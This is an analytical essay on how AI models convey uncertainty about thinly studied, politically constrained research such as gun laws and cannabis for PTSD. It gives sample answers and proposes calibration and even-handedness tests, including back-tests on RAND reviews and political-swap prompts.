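*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a finding that the phrase "I'm not sure" made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. But the phrase is ambiguous on a thinly studied question. The model may not have learned something that researchers know, which a reader could search for, or nobody may know the answer. If the problem is a lack of research, "Hardly anyone has studied this" is clearer.

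A model's statement of confidence can also discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which one detailed display of uncertainty led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Naming the main study or review in the answer at least makes checking easy for those who want to.

### When to mention the politics

A model should mention the politics of research only when they change how the reader should interpret a lack of findings or a low grade.

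The politics is worth a brief mention in an answer about defensive gun use, because readers may otherwise take the lack of findings as a sign that the laws do no harm. It is also worth mentioning when evidence is graded low mainly because nobody would fund a feasible trial, since readers should then expect the answer to change once someone funds one.

Politics explains little about why the evidence on red-flag laws is limited, so a paragraph about Congress would distract the reader from the main reasons. RAND economist Rosanna Smart told Ideastream Public Media that the laws were relatively recent and that the studies covered too few states to generalise to the whole country.

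When a model mentions a restriction, it should state who did what, when, and what happened to the research. For example, it could write, "In 1996 Congress barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control, and the agency then largely stopped funding gun research." Someone who writes "the gun lobby strangled the science" is asking the reader to take a side, and so is someone who writes only "there was never a ban," even though that statement is true.

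The rule should apply to restrictions whichever side imposed them. If someone asks about genetics and education, and NIH's refusal to share data has left part of the question open, the model should mention that refusal as readily as it would mention the Dickey Amendment. If the only evidence is one researcher's account or a survey, the model should say so. A simple check is to imagine that the other party had imposed the restriction and ask whether the model would still write the same sentence.

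One objection is that even a neutral mention of political interference persuades people. Readers who learn that politicians discouraged a line of research tend to assume the politicians were afraid of the answer. That inference is usually weak, but a chatbot can't stop people from making it. A developer could also slant a model without having it say anything false, by having it bring up politics only when the missing studies might have helped one side.

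But leaving out the politics also influences readers. In the earlier calculation, the same lack of findings lowered a 60% probability to 14% in a well-studied field and to 58% in a restricted one. A reader who doesn't know about the restriction will make the larger reduction. Since both choices influence readers, it makes sense to choose the one that brings their beliefs closer to what the evidence supports.

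The objection is still a good reason to keep the mention short and to follow it immediately with its implication, "so the lack of studies is weak evidence either way". It is unknown whether that clause stops readers from assuming the worst. The experiments on uncertainty described above didn't test this, but it would be easy to test by showing people the same answer with and without the clause.

### Child-access laws and youth deaths

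The evidence here is about as strong as it gets for a US gun law, and a cautious model might undersell it:

> Some studies suggest that child-access prevention laws may reduce gun deaths among young people, but the correlation may not be causal, and more research is needed.

Nothing in this answer is false, but it would do equally well for almost any law in RAND's review. "Some", "suggest" and "may" are three hedges on one claim. The warning about correlation is also misplaced, because RAND's reviewers had already discarded the studies that showed only a correlation at one point in time. A better answer would be:

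> Yes, very probably (about 90%). Laws that penalise adults for leaving guns where children can reach them seem to reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people. RAND gives this evidence its top grade, but only relative to research on other gun laws. The size of the effect is less certain, because something else may also have been lowering teenage suicides in the states that passed these laws. Clear evidence that gun owners there changed how they store their guns would strengthen the case.

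The last sentence points to a real gap in the evidence. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether these laws influence storage. If the laws don't change how people store guns, it is hard to see how they could save many lives.

The answer doesn't mention Congress, because several good studies exist and the history of their funding wouldn't change how to read them. It also doesn't discuss whether states should pass such laws, since the person didn't ask.

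### Red-flag laws and suicide

With limited evidence, a precise number is tempting:

> Yes. Red-flag laws prevent one suicide for every 17 orders that courts issue.

The figure comes from a respectable study, *Suicide prevention effects of extreme risk protection order laws in four states* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024), of 4,583 people whom courts had placed under these orders. The researchers counted the suicides in this group, estimated how many people had attempted suicide and survived, and calculated how many more would have died if they had still had their guns.

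The result depends on how likely a gun owner who attempts suicide is to use a gun. One reasonable assumption gave 17 orders per suicide prevented and another gave 23. For the 4,583 people in the study, this is the difference between about 270 lives saved and about 200. The poor answer quotes the more impressive estimate as if it were a measurement. Here is a better one:

> These laws probably reduce suicides (about 75% likely, though anything from 60% to 90% is defensible). A few studies, each covering one or a handful of states, point that way. One estimated that courts prevent a suicide for roughly every 17 to 23 orders they issue, but this depends on assumptions about what people would have done with their guns. The evidence is limited mainly because most of these laws are recent. I'd be more confident if another team found the same result in other states, and less confident if suicides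 by other methods turned out to have risen.

The range is wide, and the reader can see from the rest of the answer why.

According to RAND's new online tool, household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. Adding this figure would make the answer longer and more convincing without making it better supported. The figure fits the idea that access to guns matters, but a correlation between states doesn't show what happens when a court removes one person's guns.

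### Gun laws and self-defence

Suppose someone asks whether gun laws stop people from defending themselves. Here the poor answer is very short:

> There is no evidence that gun laws prevent people from defending themselves.

Most readers will take this as a finding. In fact, Napoletano lists defensive gun use among the major gaps in RAND's review, and researchers can't agree within a factor of twenty on how often it happens. A better answer would be:

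> Some gun laws probably do prevent people from defending themselves in some cases, but nobody knows how often. For instance, a gun in a locked safe takes longer to reach, so strict storage laws probably prevent some people from using one in time. This could happen a few times a year or thousands of times. Defensive gun use is hard to count, and there was little federal money for gun research from the late 1990s until 2019, so the lack of studies is weak evidence either way. How to weigh this unmeasured risk against the evidence that storage laws protect children is partly a question of values.

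The IPCC takes this approach when an effect's direction is easier to know than its size. A single probability would be a mistake here because "gun laws" covers very different policies. The chance that storage laws ever prevent a defensive gun use is close to 100%, but hardly anyone has studied whether the resulting deaths outnumber the lives saved.

The answer covers the politics in one clause, after the difficulty of counting. It doesn't say who was behind the restriction, because that doesn't affect what the reader should conclude. It brings up values because someone who asks this question is probably weighing a law's drawbacks, and the answer mentions a benefit that could outweigh them. If the person wanted only the facts, a model could drop the answer's last sentence.

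### Cannabis and post-traumatic stress

When someone asks whether cannabis helps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a model can easily let the politics stand in for the evidence:

> Many veterans say that cannabis eases their PTSD, but federal restrictions have prevented scientists from confirming it.

The word "confirming" assumes that the missing studies would have found a benefit. The answer also omits a trial that scientists did manage to finish. A better version includes it:

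> Cannabis probably doesn't help PTSD by much, though the evidence is thin. I'd put the chance that it works noticeably better than a placebo at about 35%. In a trial of 80 US veterans, published in 2021, none of the three types of cannabis tested clearly worked better than the placebo. A trial that small could easily miss a modest benefit, and a larger one could change my estimate a lot in either direction. Federal rules made these trials slow and difficult for decades, so the small number of trials is weak evidence about whether cannabis works. The evidence for trauma-focused therapy is much stronger.

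Someone who started at 40% and treated the trial as having a null result and a power of 0.2 would end up at 36%, so the answer's 35% is mostly a starting probability. The statement that a larger trial could change this estimate a lot is therefore an important part of the answer. The sentence about therapy goes beyond the question, but a person with PTSD would probably want that information.

If the person replies, "So there is no evidence," the model shouldn't agree just to be pleasant. It could answer: "There is a little, and it's slightly discouraging. The trial found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. There hasn't been a large trial." This corrects the claim that there is no evidence without making the evidence sound better than it is.

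Then the person writes, "So it was covered up." A model could give in and agree that the government buried the truth, or it could dismiss the idea as a conspiracy theory. The second reply would be unfair, because the restrictions were real. A better one starts with what the person has right:

> The government did make this research hard. Until 2021 scientists had to get their cannabis from a single approved grower, and the veterans' trial took six years to go from first approval to first patient. But I don't know of any hidden results. This trial's results came out, and they didn't show a clear benefit. Nobody knows what the trials that never happened would have found, so the delays don't make it more likely that cannabis works.

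The estimate should stay at 35% throughout the conversation because the person has offered two opposing interpretations but no new evidence. A model that went along with both might lower its estimate to 10% and then raise it to 60% without having learned anything about cannabis. If the person mentions a sound trial that the model had overlooked, that would be a reason to change the estimate.

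## How to test whether a model does this well

Even if a model keeps its estimate at 35% through a whole conversation, you can't tell from that one conversation whether the estimate was good. Measuring calibration takes many questions with known answers, and politically constrained fields rarely have enough of them. Researchers have recently tested parts of the skill on questions whose answers are known.

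### Weighing evidence when the answer is known

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a test from 96,000 biological hypotheses. A typical one is that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. Scientists had already tested each hypothesis directly. The researchers hid that result from the model, showed it up to 16 results from related experiments, and asked how likely the hypothesis was to be true. Half of the hypotheses were true.

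Two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the hypotheses fairly well when tested. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.737. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

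AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, while the Brier score also depends on how high they are. Suppose a model gives 30% and 20% to two true hypotheses, and 10% and 5% to two false ones. It has ranked them perfectly, but its Brier score is 0.29.

The frontier models had a similar problem, because their probabilities were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, meaning that the models too often expected hypotheses to be false, not that they hedged towards 50%. A model with the same fault on gun laws would often tell people that an effective law probably doesn't work. Telling the models to start from 50% made them somewhat better calibrated but worse at ranking.

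Every untrained model also overreacted to individual results. The worst was Qwen3, an open model, when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were about eight times too large in log odds, so a result that justified moving from 50% to 57% would have moved it to 91%. The frontier models overreacted too, but less. This fault would do a lot of damage in a field with few studies, where one new paper can be most of the evidence.

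Training helped considerably. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 on scoring rules such as the Brier score, which give a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability it actually believes. The most accurate version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820, better than both frontier models. But it still overreacted to single results, while another version with a slightly worse Brier score updated by almost the right amount. A developer therefore needs to check how a model updates as well as how its final answers score.

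It isn't clear how far such training would carry over to gun laws. When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it stayed fairly well calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Even then, it may have stayed calibrated only because half the hypotheses in each area were true, whereas nobody knows what share of gun laws work.

### Sceptical users and conflicting documents

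*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models retreat to false balance when a user sounds sceptical. The study kept its questions on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution the same while varying the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical. It used 135,000 responses from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

None of the models backed down. On climate change, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen used somewhat more, and Mistral hardly changed. A calibrated model wouldn't sound surer, as Llama did, just because someone disagreed with it.

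Llama rebutted vaccine myths less firmly when the user was sceptical, which is when a weak rebuttal could do the most harm. Some problems appeared only in longer conversations. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, Llama stated facts less firmly and corrected myths more firmly, so its average firmness barely changed. That part of the study used only a modest number of questions, and the models are much smaller than the ones most people use.

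Mistral's steadiness is less reassuring than it looked, because the model may have barely detected the user's scepticism. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were always right for Llama and Qwen, but right at most 72% of the time for Mistral. Likewise, a model whose confidence stays the same when the politics change could be impartial, or it could be ignoring that part of the prompt.

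*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how models handle documents that disagree. It splits an answer into claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. One version of the score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. Another is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged across claims. Lower is better on both, and a model can lower its score by qualifying a claim so that it fits more of the documents.

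The labels are reliable enough to be useful. On 2,293 test cases, the method correctly detected whether a claim had conflicting documents 93% of the time.

Models asked to write reports from conflicting documents did much worse. Across 100 short reports, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Telling it to hedge, or giving it detailed rules for hedging, lowered this only to 50%. The detailed rules made Qwen3-32B slightly worse. Part of the poor result may come from the scoring, because "A reports X, but B reports Y" can count as two one-sided claims even if the report is balanced.

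Showing a model the conflicts in its first answer and asking it to try again worked better. On a test of common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 85% to 89%. But another model dropped a correct answer about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, because several authoritative-looking documents were wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all documents as equally reliable.

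Their score also doesn't work when research is missing. If nobody has studied a law's harms, no document contradicts the claims about its benefits, so an answer that mentions only the benefits gets a perfect score.

None of these three studies tests whether a model responds correctly to political limits on research. Igoe and colleagues come closest by suggesting that their method be used to see how models weigh conflicts of interest and researchers' affiliations. For politically constrained fields, a developer would have to combine several imperfect tests.

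### Back-testing on RAND's reviews

In a back-test, a forecaster sees only what people knew at some past date, and the tester scores the forecasts against what happened later. RAND's reviews of gun-policy research make this possible because the reviewers graded many of the same laws in 2018, 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2026.

The table follows four types of law from RAND's first edition. The later grades come mainly from RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), its announcement for 2023, and The Trace (2024). The 2023 grade for red flag laws comes from Reason's *Red Flag Laws*.

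| Law and effect | 2018 | Later grades |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods: fewer firearm suicides and total homicides | Inconclusive | Moderate in 2020 and 2026 |
| Minimum purchase age of 21: fewer suicides among young people | Limited | Limited in 2020, moderate in 2023, supportive in 2024 |
| Red-flag laws: fewer suicides | Not reviewed | Inconclusive in 2020 and 2023, limited in 2024 and 2026 |
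| Stand-your-ground laws: more firearm homicides | Limited | Supportive in 2020 and 2026 |
| Stand-your-ground laws: more total homicides | Moderate | Moderate in 2020, supportive in 2026 |

For these four types of law, six effects went from "inconclusive" to a finding, in each case of fewer deaths. Four are the effects of waiting periods on firearm suicides, total suicides, firearm homicides and total homicides. The other two are the effects of red-flag laws on firearm suicides and total suicides. Purchase-age and stand-your-ground laws aren't counted because they started above "inconclusive" for the effects in the table.

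RAND's ratings of the evidence on other gun laws changed in the same direction. By 2023, it had found limited evidence that bans on high-capacity magazines reduce mass shootings, and that laws making banned owners surrender their guns may reduce killings of intimate partners. It had also raised its rating of the evidence that shall-issue carry laws increase violence. None of the upgrades in RAND's 2020 and 2023 announcements favoured looser gun laws.

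All six effects were in the direction gun-control supporters claim, but they come from only two laws. Studies of one law's effects often use the same states and methods, so it is safer to count two laws than six effects. If each result were independent and equally likely to go either way, two would both favour gun control one time in four, and six would all do so one time in 64. The record is therefore some evidence that the next "inconclusive" grade to change will also favour gun control, but much weaker evidence than "six out of six" suggests.

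Most inconclusive grades don't change, either. In 2020, RAND listed seven types of law for which it had found only inconclusive evidence. By 2024, it had reached a finding on at least two of them, red-flag laws and surrender laws. If exactly two had changed, a forecaster who gave each of the seven a two-in-seven chance of changing would have had a Brier score of about 0.20. A model forecasting changes like these would therefore need to beat about 0.20, not just 0.25.

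Grades can also fall. In 2018 the reviewers found moderate evidence that gun prohibitions related to mental illness reduce violent crime, but in 2020 they rated that evidence as limited. A back-test that included only upgrades would reward a model for always predicting an upgrade.

It would make sense to ask whether a later edition will report a finding on each effect and, if so, in which direction. The direction is closer to what people want to know. For red-flag laws, the test could use what was known in 2020. KUNC, a Colorado radio station, reported that RAND rated the evidence on suicide as inconclusive and found one widely cited study too limited because it covered only two states. A separate 2017 study had estimated that Connecticut's law prevented about one suicide for every 11 gun removals. A model with this information might have given a 35% chance of a finding by 2024, and an 80%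 chance that any finding would show fewer suicides. Both happened, so the forecasts would have squared errors of 0.42 and 0.04. Averaging these errors over many laws would measure the model's performance better than a single law can.

Such a test has serious limits. The same team led all five reviews, so a model could score well by learning how those reviewers think. The evidence also overlaps from one edition to the next. The third edition had only 29 more studies than the second, but that was enough for RAND to upgrade its conclusions about eight policies. Forecasting the next grade therefore partly involves forecasting a few new papers.

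A higher grade also doesn't prove that a law works, since the studies behind it could share a flaw. Some people would reject the answer key. Williams, the gun-rights writer, thinks there was "little doubt about what RAND researchers would find" once the Arnolds were funding the research.

A practical obstacle is that current models were trained on the later editions, and asking one to answer as if it were 2018 won't remove that information. A developer could instead use an old model trained before the edition in question, though old models are weaker and none of today's chatbots existed in 2018. A developer could also disguise the law and its studies, then drop the cases in which the model can still name the law. But the disguise also hides background knowledge that a good forecaster would use, such as how quickly people in a suicidal crisis act.

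A developer could avoid this problem by having the model forecast the results of studies that haven't finished. RAND has no further edition scheduled, so someone else would have to provide the results. The developer could ask researchers with opposing views to agree on a study's design before anyone sees its data, then record the model's forecast and wait for the results. This is slow, but neither side could easily reject the results afterwards.

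### Swapping which side lost its research

A developer can also test a model without knowing the right answer, by checking whether it is consistent. Suppose two prompts describe the same invented gun law and the same handful of studies of its effects, and differ only in who stopped the research funding and why. In one, a conservative legislature stopped the funding because it disliked gun control, and in the other, a progressive legislature did so because it disliked gun ownership. The model should estimate the same probability that the law reduces deaths in both cases.

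The prompt has to state that the legislature stopped all studies of this law, whatever they might have found. If officials had blocked only the studies likely to favour the law, the remaining ones would be slanted, and the model's confidence *should* depend on who did the blocking. The prompt should also state that the legislature had seen no unpublished results, because if it had, its decision to block research could be evidence of what those results showed.

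An invented law makes a better test than a real one because models are trained on so much text about real gun laws. Real restrictions, such as the Dickey Amendment and NIH's limits on genetic data, also differ in too many ways, so if a model is more confident about one than the other, the evidence on that one may simply be better.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so one pair of answers isn't enough. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, 100 runs of each version would measure the average difference with a standard error of about 1.4 points. An average of 62% in one version and 55% in the other would then be clear evidence of a slant. The developer should use many different laws and ask about harms as often as benefits, because a slant might appear on only some subjects.

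The wording of the answers should also be checked, because a model could give 60% both times but spend two paragraphs on the interference in one version and half a sentence in the other. A grader could compare hedges, length and mentions of politics after someone has removed the names of the two sides. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of even-handedness make similar comparisons, but they vary the political slant of the user's request, while this test keeps the request the same and varies the history of the research.

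### Changing only the reason for the gap

A model could pass the political swap by ignoring everything it reads about funding. Another test catches this by changing why no finding has appeared. As calculated earlier, the same lack of findings should lower a probability of 60% by very different amounts, depending on how likely researchers were to have found a real effect:

| Reason given for the lack of findings | Where 60% should end up |
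|---|---|
| Well-funded researchers had a 90% chance of finding a real effect | About 14% |
| Legislators cut the funding, leaving researchers a 10% chance of finding a real effect | About 58% |
| The subject was hard to study, leaving researchers a 10% chance of finding a real effect | About 58% |

The prompt has to supply these chances and the chance of a false positive (10% in the first case and 1% in the other two) for the numbers to come out this way. The developer should also run a version without numbers, because users rarely supply any. That version has no exact right answer, but the model's confidence should still fall much further after a thorough search than after a funding cut.

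The most revealing comparison is between the last two rows. If a model answers 58% when the subject was hard to study but 75% when legislators cut the funding, it is treating political interference as evidence that the claim is true. A model that answers 14% in all three cases is treating every absence of evidence as the result of a thorough search. A model that answers 60% in all three cases is close to the right answer in two of them but badly wrong in the other.

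Including some questions with false premises would also be useful. For example, a user might claim that the government banned research on whether vaccines cause autism, then ask what to make of the missing studies. The model should correct the premise and point to the large studies that exist. A model that accepted the claimed ban and adjusted its probability would fail, even if its arithmetic was correct.

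### Comparing a model with opposing experts

RAND's survey of gun-policy experts is another check. For *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021), 173 people, including academics, commentators, congressional staff and people nominated by advocacy groups, estimated how 19 policies would affect ten outcomes. The researchers sorted them by the policies they favoured into a "permissive" camp of 26, who wanted looser gun regulation, and a "restrictive" camp of 147, who wanted tighter regulation.

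The camps even disagreed about the direction of some effects. The typical restrictive expert thought that stand-your-ground laws, carrying without a permit and abolishing gun-free zones would each increase firearm homicides. The typical permissive expert thought each would reduce them. They disagreed just as sharply about how getting a gun changes a household's risk of homicide:

| Person | Median permissive estimate | Median restrictive estimate |
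|---|---|---|
| Gun owner | 25% lower risk | 10% higher risk |
| Owner's spouse or partner | 15% lower risk | 21% higher risk |
| Child in the household | 15% lower risk | 15% higher risk |

A developer could ask a model the same questions and see how close its answers are to each camp's. The model should be given the same assumptions as the experts, because some details of a policy could change the answer. RAND's *Gun Policy Expert-Opinion Tool* gives the wording of each policy. The waiting period is ten days, for example, and experts had to assume that the state already required background checks for all gun sales. If a model's answer assumed a three-day wait in a state without those checks, it would not be comparable to the experts' answers.

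Averaging the answers of all 173 experts would be a mistake, because 85% of them belonged to one camp. Smart and colleagues warn that the size of each group doesn't show how common its views are among experts in general. The midpoint between the camps isn't a safe target either. It would put a gun owner's own risk about 7.5% lower, an estimate that no study supports and that might satisfy nobody.

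Instead, the developer could look for a pattern across the policies. Where the evidence is strong, the model's estimates should be closer to those of whichever camp the evidence supports. For stand-your-ground laws that is the restrictive camp, because RAND grades the evidence that these laws increase homicides as "supportive". Where hardly anyone has studied an effect, such as how storage laws affect self-defence, the model should give a wide range that includes some of what each camp believes. If its estimates match one camp's just as closely on the unstudied effects as on the well-studied ones, it has probably learned that camp's opinions along with the evidence.

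Points on which the camps agree are also useful for testing. Both thought that policies keeping guns from people who may not legally own them could greatly reduce firearm homicides. Both camps could be wrong, but a model would need a good reason to reject this view confidently.

Experts from both camps could also read the model's answers and mark what they think is wrong or missing. The developer shouldn't just count complaints, because one camp will have more to complain about whenever the evidence goes against it. But the developer can check specific complaints, such as that the model ignored a sound study. Smart and colleagues caution that expert opinion is no substitute for research, so the developer can use the panel to detect a slant but not to establish the right answers.

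### Catching a model that always hedges

A model that answers 50% to every question would look cautious and politically neutral, and it would pass the political swap perfectly. The choice of test questions determines whether its Brier score would reveal the problem.

Suppose a test has ten claims, five with strong evidence behind them and five with thin evidence. All five well-supported claims prove true, and so do three of the five thinly supported ones. One model gives the well-supported claims 95% and the others 60%. Another always answers 50%, and a third always answers 95%. Their Brier scores on this invented set would be:

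| Model's answers | Strong evidence | Thin evidence | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 60%, depending on the evidence | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 95% | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

On the thinly supported claims, the constant hedger does almost as well as the model that follows the evidence. The well-supported claims expose it immediately. They do nothing to expose the model that is always sure, which does badly only where the evidence is thin. A test therefore needs both, even if the developer cares mainly about thin evidence. (AUROC would catch the hedger in any set that mixes true and false claims, because giving every claim the same probability always scores 0.5.)

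When evidence is thin, a test also needs many questions. If the right probability for each claim is 60%, it takes nearly 400 independent claims for the expected gap in score between answering 60% and answering 50% to reach twice its standard error. If the right probability is 90%, nine claims are enough to distinguish 90% from 50%. RAND's reviewers had looked at just over 200 combinations of gun laws and outcomes by 2024, and The Trace reported that the evidence on few of them was rated better than "inconclusive". There aren't enough settled questions about gun laws to show that a model's 60% is better than answering 50%.

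The test of silence doesn't have this problem, because a developer can write as many prompts as needed. The constant hedger would answer 50% both when a thorough search had found nothing and when nobody had looked, and one pair of prompts would be enough to show this.
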